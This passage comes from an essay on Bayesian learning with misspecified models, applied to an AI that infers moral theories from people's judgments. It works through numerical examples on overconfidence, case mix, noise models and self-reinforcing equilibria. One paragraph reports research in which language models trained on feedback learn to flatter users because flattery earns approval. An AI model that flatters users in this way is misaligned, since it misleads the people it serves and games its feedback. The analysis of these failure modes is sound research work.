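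*The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2012) proves that misspecification removes this guarantee. The posterior still approaches a bell curve centred on a good estimate of the closest value in the model. But the curve's width reflects how much the data would vary if the model were true, while the real data can make the estimate vary far more or far less.

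Their example is a model that assumes normally distributed data with a standard deviation of 1. Suppose an AI uses this model to estimate the average rating people give a certain lie on a numerical scale of wrongness, but the ratings have a standard deviation of 3. After 900 ratings, the AI's 95 per cent credible interval extends 0.065 either side of its estimate, when it should extend 0.196. Only about 49 per cent of such intervals contain the true average rating. Asking more people doesn't raise that percentage, because the interval and the real error shrink at the same rate. If the ratings varied less than the AI assumed, its intervals would be too wide. Kleijn and van der Vaart note that the coverage can come arbitrarily close to 0 or to 100 per cent.

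Even an interval with the right coverage would only estimate the parameter value that brings the model closest to the truth. In this example that value is the true average, because the model is wrong only about the spread. But a weight inside a false moral theory may have no true value.

A common repair is to raise every likelihood to a power w between 0 and 1, so that each observation counts for less. Jewson reviews several methods for choosing w and points out that a single value generally cannot correct the uncertainty about every parameter. In the example with two theories, a w of 0.1 reduces the log odds after 100 cases from 11.68 to 1.17, or odds of about 3 to 1. After 1,000 cases, though, the odds are back at 118,000 to 1. Mildner (2026), in *Asymptotics of Gibbs Posterior Measures on Infinite–Dimensional Hypothesis Spaces*, observes that where the posteriors with and without this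 change both converge, they concentrate on the same hypotheses. The repair makes the AI slower to become certain of Outcomes but doesn't lead the AI to a better theory.

### When a theory calls a judgment impossible

*The Bayesian Way* (Sosa, Martínez and Cruz-Reyes, 2025) gives the theorem's conditions for a finite list of hypotheses. The observations are independent and come from one fixed distribution, every hypothesis has a finite divergence and a positive prior, and exactly one hypothesis has the smallest divergence. A designer can make every prior positive, and an exact tie for the smallest divergence is unlikely. Independence, a fixed distribution and finite divergences are more doubtful when the evidence is moral.

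The condition of finite divergence fails if a theory rules out an answer that people sometimes give. Suppose the designer of the Outcomes theory assumes that nobody would object to taking the boat, and so sets the probability of "permissible" in rescue cases to 1. In fact, one person in ten objects. The first objection, which the AI encounters after about 17 cases on average, permanently reduces the probability of Outcomes to zero, however well the theory predicted the other judgments.

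If every theory on the list gives probability 0 to an answer the AI receives, that answer eliminates all of them. Bayes' rule then requires the AI to divide 0 by 0, so it has no posterior. Bervoets, Faure and Renou (2024) avoid this problem in *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models* by assuming that every hypothesis gives positive probability to every possible observation.

Probabilities close to 0 can also change the result. If Outcomes gives "permissible" a probability of 0.99 in rescue cases rather than 0.9, its overall divergence rises from 0.214 to 0.300, which is still below the 0.330 for Constraints. At 0.999, the divergence is 0.434, and the AI becomes certain of Constraints instead. The theory's moral content is the same each time, and few designers would have a firm opinion on whether 1 person in 100 or 1 in 1,000 will object. The result changes because, as Jewson explains,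 the loss on an observation is minus the logarithm of its predicted probability, and this loss grows without limit as the probability approaches 0. Rare answers to which a theory assigns a very low probability can therefore outweigh a great many that it predicts well.

A designer can easily keep every divergence finite by never using a probability of 0 or 1, but still has to choose between values such as 0.99 and 0.999.

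### Judgments that depend on one another

People discuss moral questions, read the same books and grow up in the same communities, so their judgments are rarely independent. Fudenberg (2024) mentions a mistaken belief in independence as one way a learner can end up with a misspecified model.

Suppose the AI's 100 judgments come from ten groups of ten people, and everyone in a group considers the same case and repeats the same answer. The AI has heard only ten independent judgments, but it counts each one ten times. The average change in the log odds is the same as before, so with enough groups the AI still ends up favoring Outcomes. In a sample of this size, however, it favors Constraints about one time in three, usually at odds of more than 1,000 to 1. The AI's confidence is then extreme and depends largely on which groups it happened to ask.

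Mathematicians have tried to prove Berk's result without assuming that observations are independent. Shalizi replaced the KL divergence of a single observation with a rate, the average divergence per observation over a long sequence. Hypotheses with a rate above the lowest possible rate should lose their credence, provided that the log-likelihood per observation converges in the long run.

Shalizi's example is a sequence of 0s and 1s in which the 1s always come in blocks of even length. The learner considers only hypotheses that predict the next symbol from a fixed number of previous symbols. All of them are false, because in a long enough run of 1s those symbols don't reach back to the start of the run, so the learner can't tell whether its length so far is odd or even. Using more previous symbols gives a better approximation, but no finite number is enough.

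Statisticians relied on these theorems for 17 years. In November 2026, Mildner reported that the proofs of five of Shalizi's six theorems fail, including the proof that the posterior converges. The remaining theorem, which needs only a small correction, limits how fast a hypothesis's posterior density can grow in the long run. It implies that the density of any hypothesis whose divergence rate is above the lowest shrinks exponentially.

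Mildner also gave a counterexample to Shalizi's theorem about the speed of convergence. A learner tosses a fair coin and considers every probability of heads from 1/4 to 3/4, but its prior density falls extremely steeply towards 1/2. The posterior approaches 1/2 more slowly than the theorem allows. So a prior can delay learning considerably even if it gives some weight to every neighbourhood of the best hypothesis.

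The main conclusion still holds in a different form, because Mildner proved convergence theorems for dependent data and false hypotheses. Roughly, these theorems require that the likelihoods do not make bad hypotheses look much better than they are, except for a set of hypotheses whose total prior probability is very small.

These theorems also cover spaces in which no hypothesis is the closest. Suppose an AI considers every theory that gives promises a weight above 0, but the data fit best with a weight of 0. Halving the weight then always improves the fit, so no theory in the space fits best. Mildner showed that the posterior still concentrates on hypotheses whose divergence is within any chosen margin of the lower limit. The AI would keep shifting its credence toward smaller weights without ever settling on one.

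Whether moral judgments meet Mildner's conditions is an empirical question. The theorems allow people to influence one another, but they require the evidence to have stable long-run averages against which the theories can be compared.

### A source that changes

Moral opinion has changed greatly over the centuries, and an AI that learns for long enough will see the distribution of judgments shift. Suppose the AI has heard 1,000 judgments in the original proportions, and approval of taking the boat then falls from 90 to 80 per cent. Constraints is now the closest theory, with a divergence of 0.201 against 0.240 for Outcomes. The log odds in favour of Outcomes have already reached about 117 and now fall by only about 0.039 per judgment, so the AI needs roughly 3,000 further judgments before it gives the two theories equal credence again.

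Bayes' rule weights old and new judgments equally here because people's error rates are fixed under both theories. A learner could instead include hypotheses about how opinion changes. It would then have to decide whether a given change came from moral progress, a new bias or a different mix of respondents, which it could not do from the judgments alone.

### A learner that affects its own evidence

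Berk's theorem also assumes that the learner does not influence the data, which Fudenberg states as a condition that the data are exogenous. An AI can violate this condition by choosing its questions. If it asks mostly about cases on which its leading theories disagree, the mix of cases depends on its current credences, and so which theory is closest also depends on them.

The economists Ignacio Esponda and Demian Pouzo studied learners of this sort in 2016. They defined a Berk–Nash equilibrium, in which the learner acts on its beliefs, its actions help produce the data, and its beliefs are the closest available fit to those data. *The Uniqueness of Exponential Second-Order Expected Utility* (2026) describes Berk's limit as the belief condition of this equilibrium in the special case of passive learning, where the learner's actions don't affect the data.

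An AI that gives moral advice to the people it learns from can influence the judgements it uses as evidence. If it comes to favour Outcomes, its advice may make people more tolerant of broken promises. If their approval rose from 20 to 70 per cent, Outcomes would perfectly predict every kind of case in the example, even though breaking the promise would be as wrong as before.

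## What a credence in a false theory means

The AI that learned from judgments about boats and promises became more than 99.99 per cent certain of the Outcomes theory, which is false. A designer who suspected from the start that the true theory was missing from the list could not read a credence of 0.99 in a theory as a 99 per cent chance that it is true, and it is unclear how else to read the credence.

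Vassend (2018), in *New Semantics for Bayesian Inference*, calls this the interpretive problem and derives it from the axioms of probability. Anyone who knows that a theory is false must give it a probability of 0. If they know that every theory on a list is false, all of them get 0, and Bayes' rule can't be used to compare them. Yet scientists routinely assign probabilities to theories they know are false. For example, linguists calculate probabilities for family trees of languages by assuming that languages split instantly and stay apart forever, which they know is false.

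The problem remains even if a moral learner only suspects that the truth is missing. If there is a 20 per cent chance that the true theory is on the list, the listed theories' chances of being true add up to 0.2. Credences that add up to 1 are then five times too high on average.

### Why the meaning matters for decisions

An AI that only predicts what people will say can leave the question open. An AI that acts on its credences needs an answer. The best-known rule for acting under moral uncertainty is to maximise expected choiceworthiness, which MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord defend for theories whose values one can compare. The AI calculates, for each option,

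expected choiceworthiness = the sum, over all the theories, of credence in the theory × choiceworthiness of the option according to that theory,

and takes the option with the highest total. The rule copies the usual treatment of ordinary risk. A doctor who is unsure which disease a patient has weighs each drug's effects by the chance of each disease. A moral theory likewise gets more weight the more likely it is to be true.

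Suppose an AI has two theories, P and Q, and 99 per cent of its cases are everyday ones such as white lies. The other 1 per cent are catastrophic. For example, a company keeps using a cracked dam, putting thousands of lives at risk, because repairs would raise the price of electricity. The table shows the probability of the answer "permissible".

| | Everyday cases | Dam cases | Average KL divergence |
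|---|---|---|---|
| True distribution | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Theory P | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.007 |
| Theory Q | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.036 |

If most people are right in both kinds of case, and a theory's verdict is the answer it makes more probable, then Q always gives the right verdict, while P implies that keeping the cracked dam in use is acceptable. P's divergence in a dam case is 0.698, but dam cases are so rare that they add only 0.007 to its average. Q's divergence is 0.037 in each everyday case, because it predicts 20 dissenters in 100 and there are only 10.

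The evidence favours P by about 0.029 per case, so an AI that starts with equal credences in P and Q reaches 0.99 in P after about 157 typical cases. Suppose that keeping the dam in use has a choiceworthiness of +10 according to P and −1,000 according to Q, and that repairing it has a choiceworthiness of 0 according to both. The expected choiceworthiness of keeping it in use is then 9.9 − 10, or −0.1, so the AI has the dam repaired. After about 235 cases, its credence in P is 0.999 and the expected choiceworthiness of keeping the dam in use is about +9, so the AI leaves it as it is. Only about one of the 78 extra cases would have concerned a dam, so the AI changed its decision about a possible catastrophe mainly because P better predicts what people think of white lies.

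Caution about which model is right would help only for a while. Van Oosten and Wang (2026), in *A unified decision model for Bayesian ambiguity and non-affine statistics*, construct decision rules for people who dislike this kind of uncertainty. The rules judge each act by its worst value over a set of models derived from the posterior. As the posterior concentrates, the set shrinks and the extra caution disappears. They add a separate safeguard against misspecification, based on KL divergence. Without a safeguard like this, an AI that is nearly certain of P has hardly any uncertainty left to be cautious about.

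### The chance of being closest

Vassend's first proposal is to read a credence of 0.99 in a theory as a 99 per cent chance that it is the closest to the truth of those on the list. One can know that every theory on the list is false and still be unsure which is closest, so the axioms no longer force every credence to 0. *A Parsimonious Tour of Bayesian Model Uncertainty* (2019) similarly treats the number as the probability that a model is the most useful in its family.

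A theory can be closest to the truth by one measure and not by another. Vassend imagines scientists who fit a straight line to the relationship between air pressure and the maximum wind speed of tropical storms, although they know the true relationship is a curve. If they want to design a building that survives storms, the best line is the one with the smallest maximum error. They can then rule out some very steep lines from what they already know about storms. If they cared only about being exactly right at some point, a steep line would be a good bet, because it is likely to cross the curve somewhere. Vassend concludes that the rational credence in a false hypothesis depends partly on one's goals, whereas Bayesians traditionally put goals only in a separate utility function.

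An AI that updates by Bayes' rule already has a measure of closeness, because by Berk's result its credence goes to the theory with the smallest KL divergence. *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* (2010) points out that the closest hypotheses in this sense may be wrong about the quantities scientists care about. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, limits how wrong they can be. In a yes/no case, a theory's predicted probability differs from the true one by at most the square root of half its divergence in that case. P's average divergence is 0.007, so its error can be at most 0.084 in a kind of case that makes up half of the total, and at most 0.59 in a kind that makes up 1 per cent. The second limit is loose enough to allow P's error about the dam, which is 0.55.

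This is a problem for expected choiceworthiness. Even certainty that P is the closest theory gives no reason to think that keeping the dam in use is worth anything like +10. The AI could multiply each theory's figure by the chance that the theory is closest and add up the results, but the total would not estimate how choiceworthy the act is.

It is also doubtful that Bayes' rule gives the right probability that a theory is the closest to the truth. The rule requires a likelihood, and the statement "P is the closest theory on the list" doesn't determine one, because many different truths would make P the closest. Vassend raises this objection against statisticians who attach probabilities to such statements. He instead assigns the number to P itself, to represent a different attitude towards P, so the likelihood is still available. But he allows that, with this new meaning, it may sometimes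 be rational to update the number by another rule.

The boat and promise cases show that the worry matters in practice. Outcomes is the closest theory in those cases, but an AI that starts with equal credences and hears 100 randomly chosen judgments will give Constraints a credence above 0.99 in about 5 per cent of samples. If Outcomes were exactly true, that could happen in at most about 1 per cent of samples.

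Niiniluoto (2021), in *Vassend on Verisimilitude and Counterfactual Probabilities*, thinks that Vassend's intuition is basically correct but that the technical details need elaboration and correction. He recommends the tools in his own book *Truthlikeness*, from 1987. They separate the probability that something is the truth from a theory's closeness to it:

estimated closeness of a theory = the sum, over all possible truths, of posterior of that truth × closeness of the theory to it.

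A theory that is certainly false can therefore have a high estimated closeness to the truth. *Approaching probabilistic laws* (Niiniluoto 2021) applies the same method to unknown probabilities, and its formula also fits the surgeon case. Suppose that 70 of 100 people have answered "wrong", and that the AI initially treated every possible percentage as equally likely. The estimated KL divergence is then 0.035 for the contractualist theory, 0.164 for the Kantian and 0.337 for the utilitarian. These estimates are more informative than the odds from Bayes' rule because they show both which theory is ahead and how well it predicts.

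We can estimate how close a percentage is to the true one only because we can list all the percentages from 0 to 100. To estimate how close a moral theory is to the moral truth, the AI would need a probability for every moral theory that might be true, but it doesn't have the full list.

Niiniluoto also shows that a theory's score depends heavily on how its distance from the truth is measured. Most measures compare the probabilities of each answer, regardless of how far apart the answers are. If everyone rates a lie 2 out of 10 for wrongness, a theory that predicts 3 and a theory that predicts 10 get the same score. He sketches an alternative that measures how far probability must be shifted from the predicted answers to the true ones, and by that measure the theory that predicts 3 is much closer.

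### What would be true if the list were complete

Vassend's other proposal, taken from an earlier manuscript by Jan Sprenger, is to read 0.99 as the probability of the theory on the false supposition that some theory on the list is true. He makes this precise with David Lewis's account of counterfactuals. One considers the possible world most similar to ours in which a listed theory is true, and asks which theory is true there. A ranking of worlds by similarity to ours also ranks the theories by closeness to the truth, and vice versa, so Vassend regards his two proposals as equivalent.

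Moral theories fit this account badly. Many philosophers think that the basic moral truths could not have been different, just as 7 could not have been an even number. If they are right, no false moral theory is true in any possible world, so there is nothing to rank.

*Conditional Degree of Belief and Bayesian Inference* (Sprenger 2019) gives a version that avoids this difficulty. For Sprenger, to suppose a statistical hypothesis is to consider the worlds in which the system under study behaves as the hypothesis describes. There is a possible world in which 60 per cent of people call it permissible to keep using the cracked dam. But supposing that people give this answer doesn't include supposing that they are right.

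Sprenger holds that every probability in Bayesian inference is conditional on a model in this way. Supposing that a coin lands heads 40 per cent of the time fixes the probability of two heads in two tosses at 0.16, so everyone should agree on the likelihood. Supposing only that one of the listed hypotheses is true doesn't fix their priors. Vassend complains that this leaves people without guidance on choosing priors. Sprenger welcomes it, because he wants an account that works for Bayesians with different views about priors.

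On Sprenger's account, an AI with a credence of 0.99 in P would bet on P at 99 to 1 if the model described the situation fully and correctly, but it has no reason to make that bet in reality. Expected choiceworthiness is then also hypothetical, and identifies the option that would be best if either P or Q were true.

Hypothetical advice can still be useful. Sprenger compares a statistical model to an engineer's calculation of a cannonball's path, which ignores air resistance. The engineer uses the result but corrects it by experience and judgment. Sprenger says that how to apply a model's conclusions to the real world is an open question for all scientific modelling. The question seems harder in ethics, where the AI can check its theories only against further moral judgments.

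### A compromise between the data and the prior

A third approach drops the requirement that the posterior be the probability that something is true. Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2013), in *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions*, argue that one can validly update beliefs by replacing the likelihood with a loss function, which scores how badly each hypothesis does on the data. Ordinary Bayesian updating is the special case in which the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the hypothesis gave to the data.

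In the form that Jewson presents, the posterior is whichever set of credences makes this sum smallest:

average loss of the theories, weighted by the credences + KL(credences || prior).

The first term rewards credence in theories that fit the data, and the second penalises moving away from the prior. The table applies this to the single answer of "wrong" in the surgeon case.

| Credences (utilitarian, Kantian, contractualist) | Average loss | Distance from prior | Sum |
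|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40, 0.30, 0.30 (no change) | 0.580 | 0 | 0.580 |
| 0.19, 0.43, 0.38 (Bayes' rule) | 0.359 | 0.103 | 0.462 |
| 0, 1, 0 (certainty of the best fit) | 0.105 | 1.204 | 1.309 |

No other credences do better than those from Bayes' rule, and the calculation does not require any of the theories to be true. As Jewson points out, the result holds for anyone who agrees that this sum is the right way to judge a set of beliefs.

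That is also its weakness as a guide to action. Bayes' rule gives P a credence of 0.999 because this is the best compromise between staying close to the AI's prior and predicting answers well. The sum penalises poor predictions of what people say about dams, but not letting a dam burst. It therefore gives no reason to multiply P's +10 by 0.999. The approach does show the designer what the AI is optimising, and the designer can change it.

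### Putting the stakes into the loss

The obvious change is to give errors about dams more weight. *Principles of Bayesian Inference using General Divergence Criteria* (2018) describes the ability to connect this kind of updating to the goals of the analysis as a feature, much as Vassend's builders choose a line with their building in mind. Suppose the designer multiplies the loss in every dam case by some weight. With a weight of 5, P still has the smaller average loss relative to the truth, at 0.035 against 0.036. With a weight of 6, P's loss is 0.042 and the AI comes to favour Q.

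The designer could also count only the cases in which a theory's verdict conflicts with a person's answer. By this standard, P and Q do equally well on everyday cases, but P conflicts with 95 of every 100 answers about dams and Q with 5. The AI would then favour Q without any weights.

Both changes have statistical drawbacks. One person in 20 says it is permissible to use the cracked dam. Ordinary updating on that answer multiplies the odds of P over Q by 12, but with a weight of 6 it multiplies them by 12^6, or about 3 million. Only about ten of every 1,000 cases concern dams, so a single unusual answer can determine for a long time which theory the AI believes.

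Multiplying the loss by a constant, like raising every likelihood to a power, changes only how confident the learner becomes. In 1,000 typical cases, Q conflicts with nine fewer answers than P. If each conflict adds 1 to the loss, an AI that started with equal credences ends up with a credence of 0.9999 in Q. If each adds 0.1, it ends up with 0.71. A well-chosen scale could make the AI's confidence less arbitrary, but 0.71 would still not be the chance that Q is true.

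The larger problem is that someone has to specify how bad each kind of mistake is. Counting verdicts avoided this only because Q made no mistakes. Suppose that Q also wrongly forbids some harmless act that comes up in 5 per cent of cases. Q is now wrong five times as often as P, and the better theory to act on depends on how many needless prohibitions are as bad as one approved catastrophe, which is the kind of moral question the AI was supposed to be learning to answer.

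The AI can't get the weights of the cases from the theories on its list, because they assign different stakes to the same case. According to P, keeping the dam in use is a mild improvement. If the AI used its credences to average the stakes across theories, a rise in its credence in P would reduce the weight of the dam cases, which would help that credence rise further. The AI could ask people how serious each case is, but their answers would be moral judgments too, with the same errors and shared biases as the rest. If the designer sets the weights, part of the designer's moral view goes into the AI before it has any evidence.

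This hardly matters for the dam. Thousands of deaths are grave on nearly every moral theory, and anyone who thinks a mistake about the dam is at least six times as serious as a mistake about a white lie will choose weights that favour Q. It matters much more when theories disagree about who counts morally. The foundation head who was 99 per cent sure that a cage-free life has no moral value for a hen would see almost nothing at stake in cases about hens. If she set the weights, her AI would learn least about hens, where she might be most badly wrong.

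## Why different learners settle on different moral views

A designer who gave hens more weight than the foundation head did would end up with an AI that holds a different moral view. Many other choices can have the same effect. Two AIs can both apply Bayes' rule correctly and still become almost certain of theories that contradict each other.

Each variation below changes one thing about the original boat and promise example, so that we can study the causes separately. In the original, 60 per cent of the cases are rescues, 90 per cent of people call taking the boat permissible, and 20 per cent call breaking the promise permissible. An AI that chooses between Outcomes and Constraints then becomes certain of Outcomes.

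### Different lists of theories

Suppose a second AI receives the same judgments, but its designer never thought of Outcomes. Its list contains Constraints and a stricter theory, Consent, which forbids anything that affects other people without their agreement. Consent gives "permissible" a probability of 0.3 in rescue cases and 0.1 in promise-breaking cases, so its average divergence is 0.494, compared with 0.330 for Constraints. After 100 cases in the expected proportions, the second AI favours Constraints by about 13 million to 1, while the original AI favours Outcomes by 118,000 to 1.

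The original AI's theory now permits both acts, and the second AI's theory forbids both. Only taking the boat is permissible, so each theory is wrong about one act.

Two AIs with the same evidence will agree if the closest theory on either list is on both, even if the lists differ in other ways. Suppose both designers added a theory called Reliance, which says an act is wrong if it lets down someone who was counting on the agent. Reliance gives "permissible" a probability of 0.8 in rescue cases and 0.4 in promise-breaking cases, and its average divergence is only 0.059. Both AIs would become certain of Reliance, whatever else their designers had listed.

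Even without a shared theory, two AIs must make similar predictions if each has a theory very close to the truth. Pinsker's inequality limits how far each theory's predictions can be from the truth, and the difference between two theories can't be larger than the sum of those distances. If the theories' average divergences are a and b, then

average difference between their predictions ≤ √(a/2) + √(b/2).

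The inequality holds for averages because the average of several square roots is never more than the square root of the average. When a and b are both 0.02, the predictions differ by at most 0.2 on average. To halve that limit, both designers would have to find theories with a quarter of the divergence. The limit rises to 0.5 when a and b are both 0.125, and to 1 when they are both 0.5. A limit of 1 rules out nothing. For Outcomes and Constraints, the limit is 0.73, and their predictions differ by 0.5 in every case.

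The limit applies to the average difference, so it allows large disagreements about rare cases. In the cracked dam example, theories P and Q can differ by at most 0.19 on average. They actually differ by about 0.10 on average, but by 0.55 in dam cases. Similar predictions can also lead to different verdicts, since 0.52 and 0.48 fall on opposite sides of one half.

The harm a false theory does also depends on what it is wrong about. In *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, Esponda and Pouzo (2014) compare two taxpayers who decide how hard to work under a progressive tax. Neither realises that the tax rate rises with income. One believes that tax is a fixed proportion of income, and she estimates that proportion from the average she pays. This is lower than the rate on an extra pound of income, so she works more than is best for her. The other believes that tax is a fixed sum plus a constant proportion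 of income. Her belief is also false, but she learns the true expected rate on an extra pound from her data, so she works exactly the right amount.

### Different cases

Suppose two AIs have the same list of hypotheses, Outcomes and Constraints, and the same teachers, but see different mixes of cases. The table shows how the share of rescue cases affects the result.

| Share of rescue cases | Average change in log odds of Outcomes, per case | Odds after 100 cases in the expected proportions |
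|---|---|---|
| 60% | +0.117 | 118,000 to 1 for Outcomes |
| 50% | +0.008 | 2.3 to 1 for Outcomes |
| 49.2% | 0 | Even |
| 40% | −0.100 | 22,500 to 1 for Constraints |

People's opinions about the boat and the promise are the same in every row. An AI that learns from an emergency service might hear mostly about rescues, while one that learns from an advice column might hear mostly about broken promises. The two AIs could end up with opposite moral theories even if the people who taught them didn't disagree about morality.

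It is hard to say which case mix is right. A designer could match how often cases occur in everyday life, but then rare catastrophes would count very little, as they did with the dam. The designer could instead give every kind of case equal weight, which sounds more neutral, but the result would then depend on how the designer sorts cases into kinds. With two kinds, rescues and broken promises, rescues get half the weight and Outcomes wins. If the designer splits broken promises into those made to friends and those made to strangers, and people judge both alike, rescues get only a third of the weight and Constraints wins.

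### Different noise models and teachers

The noise model can also reverse the result, as it did when Outcomes gave "permissible" a probability of 0.999 in rescue cases. The assumed shape of people's errors matters too. Suppose two AIs are learning how wrong a certain lie is, on a scale from 0 to 10. Sixty per cent of people rate it 2 and the other 40 per cent rate it 9. One AI's designer assumes that ratings follow a normal distribution around the true value, and the other's assumes a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and makes large errors more common. Esponda and Pouzo note that the closest hypothesis follows the mean under normal errors and the median under Laplace errors. As ratings accumulate, the AI that assumes normal errors therefore becomes certain that the lie rates 4.8, and the AI that assumes Laplace errors becomes certain that it rates 2.

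Two groups of teachers can also lead an AI to different theories even if the majority verdict on every case is the same in both groups. When approval of taking the boat fell from 90 to 80 per cent in the earlier example, Constraints became the closest theory, although the majority verdicts had not changed. An AI taught from the start by people who approve at the lower rate has about 1 chance in 10,000 of favouring Outcomes after 10,000 cases. The theory the AI favours depends on the size of the minority, which may have little to do with which act is right.

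### When actions decide which cases come up

An AI's decisions can affect which kinds of cases it sees. Suppose it can work for an emergency service, where 60 per cent of its cases are rescues, or for a mediator, where 40 per cent are. In either job it hears people's judgments about its cases, and it takes whichever job is better according to the theory it currently favours. The emergency service is better under Outcomes, because more welfare is at stake there, and the mediator is better under Constraints, because mediators help people keep their promises.

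The AI joins the emergency service if it favours Outcomes and the mediator if it favours Constraints. In either job, the evidence supports the theory the AI already favours. Suppose many identical copies start with equal credences in the two theories. A few early judgments decide which job each copy takes, and roughly half the copies end up certain of each theory, even though they all have the same list of theories, noise model, teachers and choice of jobs.

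Each outcome is a Berk–Nash equilibrium, because the AI's job is the best one by its own beliefs, and those beliefs are the closest available fit to the evidence from that job. Esponda and Pouzo measure the fit by a weighted divergence:

weighted divergence = the sum, over all situations and actions, of how often the learner takes that action in that situation × KL(truth || hypothesis) for what follows.

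The weights come from the learner's own strategy, so a strategy can produce the evidence that makes it look optimal. A Nash equilibrium, the standard concept in game theory, also requires the strategy to be optimal given the learner's beliefs, but it requires those beliefs to be correct. Esponda and Pouzo prove that every game of the kind they study has at least one Berk–Nash equilibrium, and that if Bayesian learners' behaviour settles down, it settles on a Berk–Nash equilibrium.

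A learner can also mislead itself without changing which cases come up. In another of their examples, an instructor praises or criticises students after a test and then sees how they do on the next one. The two results are independent, but she believes that a student's second result equals the first plus the effect of her feedback and some noise. Bad results tend to be followed by better ones, and good results by worse ones, whatever she says. Because she mostly criticises bad results and praises good ones, she concludes that criticism helps and praise harms. In equilibrium she criticises even some above-average work, and if she faced no penalty for misdescribing a student's work, she would only ever criticise. An AI learning when to blame people could make the same mistake.

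Some learners never settle on one view. Suppose that the designer sends the AI to whichever job its current theory handles worse. While it favours Outcomes, it works for the mediator, where the evidence pushes it towards Constraints. Once it favours Constraints, it goes to the emergency service, where the evidence pushes it back. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto, 2019) shows that a learner's beliefs eventually follow the frequency of its past actions, and that this frequency can settle even if the actions don't. Here the AI would spend about 46 per cent of its time with the emergency service. That brings the overall share of rescues to 49.2 per cent, at which the evidence favours neither theory on average.

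*Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) applies these ideas to language models that learn from people's feedback. A model that can't tell approval from accuracy may flatter its users, and the feedback it gets can then confirm its belief that flattery is correct. Xu and colleagues call a set of actions self-justifying if each action in it is the best response to some belief that fits data the set could produce. The only actions a learner can keep returning to are those in such a set. They conclude that a designer can guarantee a system's safety only if all these actions are safe. Both jobs in the moral example pass their test for persistence, so a designer who knew everything except the first few judgments could not tell which theory the AI would adopt.

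### Chance

Two passive learners with the same list of hypotheses, noise model, teachers and case mix can disagree because each hears a different random sample of judgments. Yang and Zhu (2018), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, studied how much learners can disagree by chance when all their hypotheses are false. Biologists who reconstruct evolutionary trees from DNA had noticed that Bayesian methods often gave conflicting trees probabilities close to 1.

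Yang and Zhu's simplest example resembles Berk's paradox. A learner tosses a fair coin and considers two equally wrong hypotheses, that it lands heads 40 per cent of the time or 60 per cent. Only the difference between heads and tails affects the odds. After 12 more heads than tails, the learner is more than 99 per cent sure of the 60 per cent hypothesis. The typical difference grows with the square root of the number of tosses, so more tosses tend to make the learner more certain.

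| Number of tosses | Chance that the learner is less than 99 per cent sure of either hypothesis |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 27.2% |
| 10,000 | 8.8% |
| 100,000 | 2.8% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9% |

When two hypotheses are equally wrong and make different predictions even in their best-fitting versions, half of the learners who are more than 99 per cent sure believe one hypothesis and half believe the other. Yang and Zhu call this behaviour "ugly".

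In problems with "good" behaviour, the credence in each hypothesis approaches a single sensible value as data accumulate. Suppose one hypothesis is that a coin's chance of heads lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and the other is that it lies anywhere between 0 and 1. If the two hypotheses start with equal credence, the prior is uniform within each range, and the coin is fair, then the credence in the narrower hypothesis is close to 5/6 in almost every large sample.

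"Bad" behaviour occurs when the best-fitting versions of two different hypotheses are indistinguishable. For example, a learner might weigh two hypotheses about an accurate balance, that it reads too high and that it reads too low, each by an unknown amount. In the best-fitting version of each, the error is 0. If the learner is right about the precision of the measurements, then with a large sample its credence in either hypothesis is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If it overestimates the precision, extreme credences are more likely. Yang and Zhu think this need not be a serious problem, because the best-fitting versions lead to the same scientific conclusion. Two AIs that disagree in this way could likewise have almost the same moral view under different names.

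Outcomes and Constraints make very different predictions, so a tie between them is of the ugly kind, in which the evidence favours neither theory on average but almost every learner comes to think it has overwhelming evidence for one of them. The tie occurs when about 49.2 per cent of cases are rescues. After 100 cases, about 65 per cent of learners would be more than 99 per cent sure of one theory. After 10,000 cases, roughly 96 per cent would be that sure, with about half of them favouring each theory.

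An exact tie is unlikely, but a near tie can cause similar problems for a long time. Yang and Zhu changed the 40 per cent hypothesis to 42 per cent, which made it closer to the truth than the 60 per cent hypothesis. After 1,000 tosses, 14.8 per cent of data sets still gave the 60 per cent hypothesis a probability above 0.99. That share stayed above 1 per cent for every number of tosses from 36 to 11,611. The problem disappeared when both hypotheses were wrong in the same direction. For example, a learner who compared 40 per cent with 42 per cent would correctly favour 42.

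Suppose exactly half the cases in the moral example are rescues. Outcomes is then slightly closer to the truth, but after 10,000 cases about 19 per cent of learners would still be more than 99 per cent sure of Constraints. That share would take about 78,000 cases to fall to 1 per cent.

Yang and Zhu found the same pattern in simulated DNA. In one simulation, four species split from their common ancestor at the same time, but the learner considered only three trees in which they split in pairs. The learner also wrongly assumed that every position in the DNA evolves at the same rate. In the largest data sets, the learner gave one of the three trees a probability above 0.99 in 97 per cent of the simulations, although the data-generating process favoured none of them. In another simulation, one of the three trees was true, but the learner still made the false assumption about rates. It gave a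 wrong tree a probability above 0.99 in 16.6 per cent of data sets with DNA sequences of 10,000 positions, and in none with sequences of a million.

Real research shows the same instability. Oelrich, Ding and colleagues (2020), in *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?*, re-examined a well-known comparison of nine models of the economy, one of which had received a probability of 0.99. They created 1,000 data sets by drawing random blocks from the original data. In 35 per cent of these, one model received a probability above 0.99, but which of five models it was depended on the data set. They also re-examined brain scans of 25 people listening to speech. The original analysis had given a probability of 1.00 to the hypothesis that the sound enters the network under study through one particular region. When they drew new samples from the same 25 people, some samples favoured another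 region just as conclusively.

Oelrich and colleagues calculated how much the log odds between two linear regression models vary from sample to sample. The variation is larger when the models make very different predictions, when they are flexible in different ways, and when they underestimate how much the data vary. It depends directly on how far the models are from each other, not on how far they are from the truth. The variation is therefore likely to be large for a short list of famous moral theories, because designers are likely to choose theories that represent the main positions in a debate, and these disagree sharply.

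One response is to fill the gaps between the theories, for example by giving the AI a hypothesis for every possible weighting of promises against welfare. *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?* (2024), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog that takes its title from the paper, reports that statisticians are usually happy with ordinary Bayesian updating when a model has continuous parameters. They are less happy with it when they have to choose from a list of separate models. But one can turn a list into a continuum or the reverse, and the post describes finding a theory that covers both cases as a big open problem.

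### Philosophers who adjust their principles

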